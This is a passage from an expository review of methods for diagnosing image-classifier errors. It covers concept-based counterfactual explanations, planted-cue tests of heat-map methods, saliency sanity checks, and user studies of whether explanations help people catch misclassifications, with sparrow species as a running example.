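These experiments measure accuracy. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) instead presents a method for identifying the cause of an individual error. The method looks for the smallest change in named concepts that would have led the network to the correct label, and the possible causes include backgrounds and image quality.

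They first built a concept bank. For each of 170 concepts, they collected 100 images that showed it and 100 that didn't, and extracted features from them with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by these features, and represented the concept by the direction in feature space that leads most directly from "absent" to "present". They kept the 168 concepts whose classifiers were right for at least 70% of new images. The concepts cover objects, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blurriness and redness.

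For a misclassified photograph x with the correct label y, the method then looks for the weights w that minimise

loss(y, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + α Σ |wᵢ| + β √(Σ wᵢ²)

Here b(x) stands for the photograph's features, and t is the part of the network that turns features into class probabilities. The loss is high when the correct label gets a low probability. Each cᵢ is the direction of one concept, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount of that concept found in the images used to learn it. As in Wong and colleagues' sparse layer, the sum of absolute values pushes most weights to zero, so the explanation involves only a few concepts. A weight is positive if more of the concept would have helped and negative if less of it would have.

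The method also limits each weight, so that it can't add a concept the photograph already has or remove one it lacks. Let m be the photograph's position on the concept's scale, positive if the concept is present, and let M be the highest position in the training images. The largest weight allowed is

0 if m > 0, and (M − m) / M otherwise

If M is 4 for snow and a photograph of a dog indoors has an m of −1, the method can add up to 1.25 units of snow. If the dog is already standing in snow, the limit is zero, so a lack of snow can't appear as the reason. The search moves the weights a little at a time to lower the total, and resets any weight that has gone past its limit. Processing one photograph takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor.

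Abid and colleagues tested the method with planted cues. They trained 20 classifiers to recognise five kinds of animal. In each classifier's training photographs, one animal always appeared with a particular cue, such as dogs with snow. They then took 50 misclassified photographs of that animal without the cue and explained each error separately.

| Method | Planted cue among the top three concepts |
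|---|---|
| Full method | 95% |
| Testing one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Full method on a classifier without the planted cue | 4% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |

A single misclassified photograph was therefore usually enough to recover the cue. In other tests, the method still found the cue in most of the 20 scenarios when only about 20% of the animal's training photographs contained it. The method can also fit one set of weights to many errors at once, which would suit analyzing all the errors in one cell of a confusion matrix.

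But finding why a classifier got one photograph wrong is harder than finding what it has learned. In one classifier's training data, elephants appeared only with buildings. It misclassified 18% of the elephants near buildings and 28% of the others, so the missing building probably accounts for only about a third of the errors in the second group. The method still put "building" in the top three for all 50 of those errors. Here the features feed directly into a linear layer, so one unit of "building" changes the elephant's logit by the same amount in every photograph, and the explanation of an individual error largely describes the class.

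With the comparison classifier, the method named water in 66% of cases for birds with water, far above the 4% average, even though nobody had planted that cue. The test can't show whether the classifier had learned a natural association between birds and water or the method tends to suggest water for birds.

When Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from the bank, the remaining concepts sometimes still pointed to it. Without "bed", the top five included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard". Without "snow", they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", from which few people would guess snow. The bank also has few concepts that would help with sparrows. It has none for breast spots or eye lines, and its beak concept only just passed the test, with 72% accuracy.

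### What the method found about image quality

Abid and colleagues gradually turned photographs of green Granny Smith apples grey until another network, SqueezeNet, no longer recognised them. As the colour faded, the weight for "greenness" rose across 25 apples, with a few exceptions. This is a controlled test of an explanation, since the researchers knew exactly what had changed. It is also a simple test, because the whole apple lost its colour and the concept bank included greenness.

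They then examined a classifier for 114 skin conditions, which was only 20% accurate. They added concepts for several kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, zoom, body hair and dark skin, most of them learned from 25 pairs of images. The method attributed one misclassification to blur, another to the camera being too far away, and a third to hair. A dermatologist considered these reasons plausible.

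These examples are weaker evidence than the apples because nobody had a sharp copy of the blurred photograph. A plausible explanation doesn't rule out other causes, especially for a classifier that is wrong four times out of five. The method also suggested "water" and "ashcan" for some photographs of skin, and Abid and colleagues expect users to discard such answers. A user who discards the implausible concepts will be left with a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. Abid and colleagues could have tested the effect of blur better by blurring a correctly classified photograph until its label changed, as they did with colour. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to rely on blur.

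Even when "blurriness" is the correct explanation for a mistake, it doesn't show whether blur hid evidence for the true species or created false evidence for the predicted one. Let a and b be the final-layer weights of the true and predicted species, and let c be the direction for blur. Removing one unit of blur changes the two logits by −a·c and −b·c. A rise in the true species' logit would suggest that blur hid evidence, and a fall in the predicted species' logit would suggest that it created false evidence. The method reports only the concept's weight, but anyone with access to the final layer could calculate both changes.

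### Why blur is hard to see on a heat map

A lawn occupies certain cells of the grid, so a map of the difference between the scores for two sparrow classes can show how much the lawn contributed. Someone can then replace those cells and see whether the label changes. Blur usually affects all the cells, so no single region of the map shows its contribution.

Lost evidence is especially hard to see, because the map is dark whether a breast spot was erased, hidden or undetected. False evidence produces a bright area, perhaps around the eye, but a real eye line would look the same on the map. A sharp copy of the photograph would help here too, because subtracting its map from the blurred photograph's map would show where evidence had appeared or disappeared.

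Other causes that have no specific location in the image raise the same problem. The skin classifier was trained on few examples of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin, with 24 images of the darkest tones and 259 of the lightest. Abid and colleagues' method ranked dark skin among the top three concepts to remove for 23 of 24 misclassified photographs. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, didn't reveal this because skin tone is a property of most of the image. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues that a heat map can't display.

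A concept direction avoids this difficulty because it describes the features of the whole photograph, so it can identify blur without locating it. But moving the features away from "blurriness" only makes them resemble those of sharper photographs. If blur has erased any trace of a breast spot, moving the features may correct the label without recovering any information about whether the bird had one.

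## Tests in which the fault is known

There is no record of what caused a natural error, so even an expert, like the dermatologist who reviewed the skin classifier's mistakes, can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. Comparing a heat map with the outline of the bird doesn't solve this problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that if a species appears in the training photographs only against trees, the network may have learned to use the trees as well to identify it. A map that highlights branches could then be wrong, or it could correctly show that the network relies on them.

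When researchers plant a fault in a classifier, they know the correct explanation in advance. Abid and colleagues' method usually found the cues they had planted, but their list of concepts already contained those cues. Other widely used methods have done less well in such tests.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several faults, one at a time. For the background fault, they placed every bird from a set of CUB photographs against a sky and every dog from another collection in a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on the backgrounds alone, it labelled skies as birds and bamboo forests as dogs 97% of the time.

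They made heat maps with 15 methods and compared each map with a reference, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. For two patches A and B,

SSIM = [(2·m(A)·m(B) + C₁) / (m(A)² + m(B)² + C₁)] × [(2·cov(A,B) + C₂) / (v(A) + v(B) + C₂)]

where m is the mean of a patch, v its variance, cov the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Identical patches score 1.

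The strict reference put all the weight on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two scored below 0.1. The relaxed reference was the method's own map of the empty background, with the animal's area blanked out. Scores against this reference ran from 0.78 to 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps can reveal a background cue.

The relaxed scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A method scores well if its map of the background stays the same when an animal stands in front of it, and a program that traced the edges in the picture without using the network could do the same. VarGrad had the highest relaxed score but was one of the two methods that scored below 0.1 on the strict reference.

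For the label fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training photographs, so some birds were labeled as dogs. They compared maps of the same training photograph from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method, so they gave little sign that a label was wrong.

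This may be partly because the network never learned many of the wrong labels. It reached 93.2% accuracy on its training photographs. If that accuracy was measured against the flipped labels, a network that separated birds from dogs perfectly but learned none of the flipped labels would have scored 90%. Where the network did not learn a wrong label, a faithful method should produce nearly the same map.

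Influence functions, another kind of explanation, looked more promising for this fault. They estimate how much a network's error on one photograph would change if a given training photograph counted for more in training. In a trial with 50 mislabelled photographs, Adebayo and colleagues ranked each training photograph by its estimated influence on the network's error on that same photograph. They had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find the mislabelled ones. They caution that the method needs much more testing.

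### What 54 people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. In the training data for one faulty network, each of ten breeds had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and blue sky for the Chihuahua. The test photographs had the same backgrounds. Participants saw photographs, the network's predictions of the breed, and heat maps. They then rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

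Each participant saw three kinds of map. A gradient map scores each pixel by how strongly the class score reacts to it. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The average ratings were:

| Heat map | Sound network | Network that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
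| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Most participants noticed that the faulty network's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Some recommended the network anyway, and with Integrated Gradients, participants rated it slightly above the sound network.

Participants rejected other faulty networks, including one trained on random labels and one whose last layer had random weights, much more firmly than the network that relied on backgrounds. But those other networks predicted the wrong breeds, and participants mostly gave the predictions, not the maps, as their reason. The network that relied on backgrounds predicted the right breeds because the backgrounds matched those it had learned, so participants could not detect its fault from its predictions.

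This differs from debugging a confusion, where people start with a wrong prediction and need the map to find its cause. Adebayo and colleagues add that their participants could recognise dog breeds, and that people who don't know the classes might rely more on the maps.

### Forcing the network to use the cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, disputed the reference maps in the bird-and-dog test. They trained a network on the same data and found it accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone, and both together. The 97% therefore shows that the background was enough for the network to choose a label, but the network may also have used the animals, so a map with some weight on the bird could have been correct.

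To force a network to use the cue, Zhou and colleagues made the birds themselves uninformative. They picked pairs of species that a network trained on CUB often confused, such as the Common Tern and the Forster's Tern, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species. Within a pair, they kept each label with probability r and otherwise switched it to the other species. Then they altered every photograph that now carried one of the two labels. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

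p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so a network that scores far above 50% must be using the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 scored above 95%.

There were five kinds of alteration: blur around the edges of the picture, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a heat map's weight that fell in the altered region R:

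share(R) = Σ |s(i)| over the pixels in R / Σ |s(i)| over all pixels

where s(i) is the score of pixel i. For these networks the share should be close to 100%. None of the five methods they tested, which included Grad-CAM, came close consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides credit among pixels using a rule from game theory. On average it put 69% of the weight in R when R covered 40% of the picture. A map that scattered its weight at random would have put 40% there.

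The maps were often better at showing a watermark than at showing its absence, although a network can base a label on either. These methods therefore seem least reliable when the evidence is a missing field mark. For example, if a network chose Chipping Sparrow partly because the breast had no spot, a correct map would highlight the bare breast.

Zhou and colleagues also raised r above 0.5, so that both the bird and the alteration carried information about the label. There is no single right answer in this case, but the rule behind SHAP, the Shapley value, gives a range. Let M be the altered region, O the rest of the picture, and a(·) the accuracy the network could reach with only that information. The credit due to M is

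½ [a(M) − a(neither) + a(both) − a(O)]

For a perfect network, a(M) and a(both) are 1, a(neither) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r, so M's credit is at least ½(1.5 − r). The credits of M and O add up to 0.5, so M's share is at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% when r is 0.8. Many of the maps gave the alteration less than this. The results were no clearer for species as different as a tern and a crow than for two terns.

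Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real network. The developer trains a network that has to use a known cue, then checks whether the method highlights that cue.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

A dry run requires some idea of which cue to plant. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the person using the explanation has no such idea. Their three tasks were estimating age group from hand radiographs, grading arthritis from knee radiographs, and classifying dogs into ten breeds. In each task they tied one class to a cue, either a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

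To confirm that each faulty network relied on its cue, they first added the cue to images that the network did not assign to the cue's class, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

Let E(faulty, x) be the faulty network's heat map for image x, and E(sound, x) the sound network's. Let x⁺ be an image with the cue, G a reference map that marks only the cue, and sim the similarity of two maps, measured by SSIM. The three measures are:

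- Known cue: sim(E(faulty, x⁺), G). A high value means that the map marks the cue when someone picks the right image to look at.
- Unknown cue: sim(E(faulty, x), E(sound, x)), for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the faulty network's maps would alert anyone.
- False alarm: sim(E(sound, x⁺), E(faulty, x⁺)). A high value is bad, because a sound network then looks as if it relied on the cue.

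A variant of the false-alarm measure, sim(E(sound, x⁺), G), compares the sound network's map directly with the reference. The results for dog breeds were:

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Known cue | Blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Unknown cue | Tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
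| Unknown cue | Blur | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the reference | Tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and scores above 0.75 as high. By that standard, when the researchers knew which cue to look for, the maps revealed the tag but not the blurred background. On the radiographs, the known-cue scores for blur were even lower, between 0.13 and 0.31.

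The last row shows that a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network relied on it. The sound network's gradient maps matched the tag reference more closely than the faulty network's did (0.76 versus 0.71). For the other methods, the faulty network scored higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07.

A likely reason is that a tag has sharp edges, which activate early filters in almost any network. These methods pick up such responses even when the responses have little effect on the label. The sound network may also have reacted slightly to the tag without changing its prediction. The same could happen with a photographer's watermark or a bright flower beside a sparrow.

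The unknown-cue scores are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored around 0.4, so the maps from the faulty and sound networks did differ. But someone debugging a classifier usually has no sound version to compare it with. Two sound networks trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps, so a score of 0.4 means little unless we know how similar those maps would be.

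### Concept scores and the 200-person study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Like Abid and colleagues' method, TCAV represents each concept as a direction in the network's feature space. Like FaithTrace, it measures how fast a class's logit rises in that direction.

The TCAV scores revealed the faulty network when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as concepts, but not when they tested blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, they could not statistically distinguish the faulty networks' scores from the sound networks'. TCAV still raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps did.

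The failure on blur is a reason to be cautious about explaining errors with a "blurriness" concept, as Abid and colleagues did for skin photographs. It doesn't refute their diagnoses, because they used a different method and the planted blur affected only the background.

A method called ACE finds concepts automatically, so the user doesn't have to guess them. It cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples that Adebayo and colleagues tried, and it did not work for stripes or blur. Influence functions also depended on a good guess. If the test image contained the cue, more of the faulty network's most influential training images contained it too, but the user had to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common.

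For the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. The researchers told one group about possible misleading cues and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
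| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty network. But among people who had not been told about the cues, all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. Influential images also lowered the sound network's rating, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

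TCAV's advantage is also smaller than it first appears. Informed participants rated the sound network one point above the faulty one, whether they used TCAV or SmoothGrad. Much of TCAV's apparent advantage comes from informed users being more suspicious of both networks. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support further conclusions.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Guided Backprop had the best known-cue scores for the tag, and an earlier test suggests why this is no recommendation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed damaging the network on purpose to see whether its heat maps change. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heat map of this kind.) The check works as follows:

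1. Make a heat map of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.

If the map stays the same throughout, it can't depend on what the network learned. A related check compared the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the real ones.

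Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed when the network's weights were randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a junco was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop's maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues found the same insensitivity to the upper layers in several related methods.

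A text tag consists mostly of edges, so a method that traces edges will highlight it whether or not the network uses it. This fits Guided Backprop's results for the tag, where it had the best known-cue score and the worst false-alarm score. The problem is serious for confusions between species, because the last layers compute the species scores. A map that hardly changes when those layers have random weights can't explain why Chipping Sparrow scored highest.

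But the check favours noisy methods over clean ones. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of random noise pass it easily, because the noise before the damage is uncorrelated with the noise after it.

Some similarity between the maps is also legitimate. If the undamaged lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map will leave the lake dark both before and after the damage. In deletion tests, which blur the highest-scoring regions first, Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients. It may therefore be useful for finding regions that matter to a network, even though it is a poor guide to which class those regions support.

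The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed this modified check. In ordinary photographs with one central object, even a random network's map may fall on the object, so its similarity to the trained network's map is weak evidence about the method.

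### How much visual similarity can show

Most of these results rest on SSIM, which is a rough measure. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues made gradient maps for pictures of clothing with two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps from the two networks looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

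In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the three measures from Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study to heat maps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure and 0.996 on the other two. Adebayo and colleagues, however, gave a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images.

The formula for SSIM suggests how both could be right. For uncorrelated patches with equal means, it reduces to

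C₂ / (v(A) + v(B) + C₂)

Suppose C₂ is 0.001. If each patch has a variance of 0.05, the score is about 0.01. If the map's values are all very small, so that the variance is 0.00001, the score is 0.98. The score can therefore depend heavily on how researchers scale the maps, and it is hard to interpret without a noise baseline that uses the same scaling.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a classifier that looks at a single explanation and decides whether it came from a faulty network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. Given heat maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate for images that lacked the cue and came from unaffected classes, even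 though a person could see no fault in their heat maps.

So heat maps can contain information about a fault that people miss. But the classifier had learned from many networks with the same planted cue. Anyone who wanted to use this method on a bird classifier would first have to suspect a particular cue, then train dozens of networks with it.

### Planted faults in newer tests

Another objection is that tags and stripes are cruder than natural cues. A lawn varies between photographs, extends behind the bird and usually appears with a species only some of the time. Results for planted cues could therefore be too optimistic, because a tag is easy to spot, or too pessimistic, because a lawn is easier to see on a map than planted background blur.

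*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-generated images instead of natural photographs to give researchers full control. The dataset contains 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, modelled on CUB. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and researchers can remove any of these and measure how the prediction changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) favours such interventions because the reference then comes from the model's own behaviour. A reference fixed in advance may not match what the model does, as happened with the birds on sky. But removing a part of a FunnyBird never turns it into another valid species, so the dataset can't reproduce the error in which a tree sparrow with a hidden breast spot is mistaken for a Chipping Sparrow.

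*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) comes closer to planting a confusion between classes. The researchers added a small patch to some training images of dogs, then pasted it onto test images of ships to see whether the network would classify them as dogs. Their method produces a map linking an error to regions of particular training images. As more of the training dogs carried the patch, more of the map's strongest values fell inside it. Unlike most planted tests, this one lets researchers apply explanations to wrong answers whose cause is known, although few networks would otherwise confuse a ship with a dog.

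*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that use both images and text. Its method measures how much a prediction depends on the image and on the text, then compares this with the model's usual pattern. It flagged every case with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, and raised no false alarms on inputs without a cue. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but this test was easier to pass than the 2022 false-alarm test, in which the cue was present but the network didn't use it.

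*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested whether explanations reflect what a network stops using, rather than whether they reveal the cue itself. The study planted a shortcut in a growing share of the training images. This made the network rely less on real concepts, so it became less accurate on clean images. With the paper's own method, the scores for real concepts fell as that accuracy fell, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. For a version of the concept bottleneck model, the correlation on faces was −0.84. Its concept scores were highest when every training image had the shortcut and accuracy on clean images had collapsed.

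These tests from 2025 and 2026 involve digits, faces, medical images, ships and dogs, but no pairs of lookalike species. The closest to that is still Zhou and colleagues' test with terns, which covered only older heat maps, not contrastive ones such as Finer-CAM.

Researchers could plant four faults using the same two sparrow species. They would train one network on photographs in which most of the Chipping Sparrows have lawns behind them. They would give another network, trained without a planted fault, photographs with the breast spot blurred or painted out, or with the label switched. They would then check whether an explanation method gives a different and correct diagnosis for each fault. The 2020 study planted several kinds of fault, but it tested each one separately and did not check whether any method could tell them apart.

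## Whether explanations help people catch and correct errors

Someone reading an explanation may want to notice that a prediction is wrong, find out why, or name the right class. These tasks require different knowledge. Someone can doubt the label "Chipping Sparrow" because the classifier gave it a probability of only 40%, without knowing what went wrong. A birder can recognise an American Tree Sparrow by its breast spot and still not know why the network misclassified the bird. Many experiments test only one of these tasks, so their results are weak evidence about the other two.

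### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

The simplest experiment shows people a photograph, a prediction and an explanation, and asks whether the prediction is right. Someone who accepts everything will do perfectly on the right predictions and miss every wrong one. A useful measure is therefore the gap between two acceptance rates:

gap = share of right predictions accepted − share of wrong predictions accepted

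A gap of 0 means that people can't tell right from wrong at all.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. In some of them, workers saw one CUB photograph at a time with an explanation of the network's prediction, and rated how likely the prediction was to be right. The researchers hid the species names so that workers had to rely on the explanation. They tested Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heat map, and ProtoTree compares the photograph with one prototype after another in a decision tree.

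| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

With every explanation method, workers accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. They had no group without explanations because the class names were hidden, so those workers would have had nothing to judge by. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the trust came from the explanations and how much from a general habit of saying yes.

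*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* objects that the HIVE studies hid the prototypes' similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so workers did not follow the classifier's procedure. Showing the full explanation would be more faithful, but few people would read all of it, because a ProtoPNet explanation of one CUB prediction has ten prototypes, each with its source photograph, heat map, score and weight.

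Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a group without explanations. They recruited 320 people, about half of whom judged ImageNet predictions and half predictions of dog breeds. Everyone saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map, and one saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. As a control, one group's heat maps came from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and never consults the classifier. For dogs, the results were:

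| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation, another heat map | 56.67% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 61.67% |
| Three nearest training photographs | 57.20% |

None of the explanations helped, and Extremal Perturbation and the nearest photographs made people significantly worse. Grad-CAM did no better than the control map, which contains no information about the classifier. For this task, Grad-CAM's maps apparently showed people little more than where the dog was.

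A third of these photographs contained adversarial changes. When Nguyen and colleagues left those out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown the nearest photographs scored highest, at 82.88%. A rule that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence scored 81.14%. People shown heat maps or only confidence scores did worse than the rule. The ranking of explanations thus depends on which errors the test contains.

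On ImageNet, the nearest photographs were the most helpful explanation even with the altered images included, at 76.08% compared with 72.44% for confidence alone. Most people know what everyday objects look like, so they can easily see when a photograph doesn't match its supposed neighbours. For dogs, however, the neighbours often came from a breed that looks almost identical to the right one.

Both studies also checked whether automatic scores for heat maps predict how well people do. Maps that fit the object more closely helped people little or not at all, which is a reason to be cautious about localisation scores such as those reported for Finer-CAM and DINO-QPM.

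### Showing the other candidates

Explanations that show the most similar training photographs from the predicted class are misleading when species look alike. If a network labels a tree sparrow as a chipping sparrow, the most similar chipping sparrows in the training set will look like good evidence for the label, and the reader won't see how well photographs of tree sparrows would have matched.

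Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested classifiers that compare five patches of the new photograph with patches of training photographs and mark the matching pairs for the user. In a study of birds with 355 people, the marked patches helped users reject wrong predictions more accurately than the other explanations did. But all the examples came from the predicted species, and according to the later *PCNN* study, users in this experiment accepted 81.5% of the wrong bird predictions.

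PCNN (probable-class nearest neighbours) shows one training photograph from each of the most probable species. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on CUB with 60 people who were not bird experts. Thirty-three saw five photographs of the predicted species, and 27 saw one from each of the top five.

| Photographs shown | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the predicted species | 90.99% | 77.72% | 13.3 points |
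| One from each of five species | 79.78% | 50.69% | 29.1 points |

Overall accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%. People became more sceptical of all predictions, but the gap between how often they accepted correct and incorrect ones more than doubled, so they also became better at distinguishing the two.

Whether this would help in practice depends on how often the classifier errs. If e is the share of wrong predictions, then

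accuracy = (1 − e) × share of right predictions accepted + e × share of wrong predictions rejected

About half of the predictions in the study were wrong, but the classifier's normal error rate on CUB is 11.4%. At that error rate, if people accepted correct and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study, they would be right 83% of the time with photographs of the predicted species and 76% with PCNN. They would be right 89% of the time if they accepted every prediction. People would be right more often with PCNN than with photographs of the predicted species only if more than about 29% of the predictions were wrong.

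PCNN therefore suits a batch of predictions that people already suspect are wrong. The 2022 study created such a batch by having the classifier label the photographs it was confident about and having people judge the rest. This combination was more accurate than either people or the classifier alone.

### Saying why the network was wrong

Researchers can't easily grade people's explanations of natural errors, so they often test whether seeing an explanation of a network helps people predict what the network will do. An explanation that shows how the network works should improve those predictions.

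In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told crowd workers that a classifier had mislabelled an ImageNet photograph, gave them the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five heat maps made with three methods. In all, 150 workers took part in two experiments.

The heat maps made people worse both times. In the first experiment accuracy was 73% with the maps and 81% without. In the second, which used the same 200 photographs for two separate groups of workers, it was 63% and 73%. Shen and Huang had also sorted the errors by their apparent cause:

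| Apparent cause, second experiment | Photographs | With heat maps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network saw only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Network chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Network relied on the scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| Wrong label in the dataset | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The maps did the most harm for lookalike classes and for errors that seemed to come from the background. The slight gains in the first two rows could be due to chance.

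The study's design partly explains the result for lookalikes. The four other options were random ImageNet classes, so a worker without a map could choose the one that resembled the object. For example, a worker could pick "Chipping Sparrow" for a misclassified tree sparrow without a heat map if the other options were "teapot", "bridge", "violin" and "bus". A test with five sparrows would be much harder, and a contrastive map might help there. Shen and Huang also showed all five maps on one page, so workers may have overlooked the useful ones.

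In a harder HIVE task with birds, workers saw explanations for four possible species without their names, then picked the species they thought was correct and the one they thought the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, workers using Grad-CAM identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They could partly tell from the maps what the network had predicted, but not that the prediction was wrong.

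Workers identified BagNet's wrong predictions only 30.0% of the time, even though BagNet predicts the species whose map has the strongest colours. This was probably because the maps for the leading species looked nearly the same.

A bad explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions from examples. Those whose examples came with uninformative heat maps predicted less well than those who saw no maps.

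People's own accounts of an error may not describe the network either. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people how misclassified digits and doodles would have to change to get the right label. Algorithms usually look for the smallest change that works, but people made larger changes that made the image more typical of its class. Similarly, a birder asked about the tree sparrow might draw a bold breast spot and a two-coloured bill. Those features are typical of the species, but the network might have needed only a slightly fainter eye line.

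### Naming the right class

Showing several candidates can also correct the label, with or without a person. In PCNN, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, the comparator, to judge whether two photographs show the same class. They then re-ranked the classifier's ten most probable classes:

1. For each of the ten classes, find the training photograph most similar to the new one.
2. Have the comparator give the pair a score between 0 and 1.
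3. Multiply this score by the classifier's probability for the class, and choose the class with the highest product.

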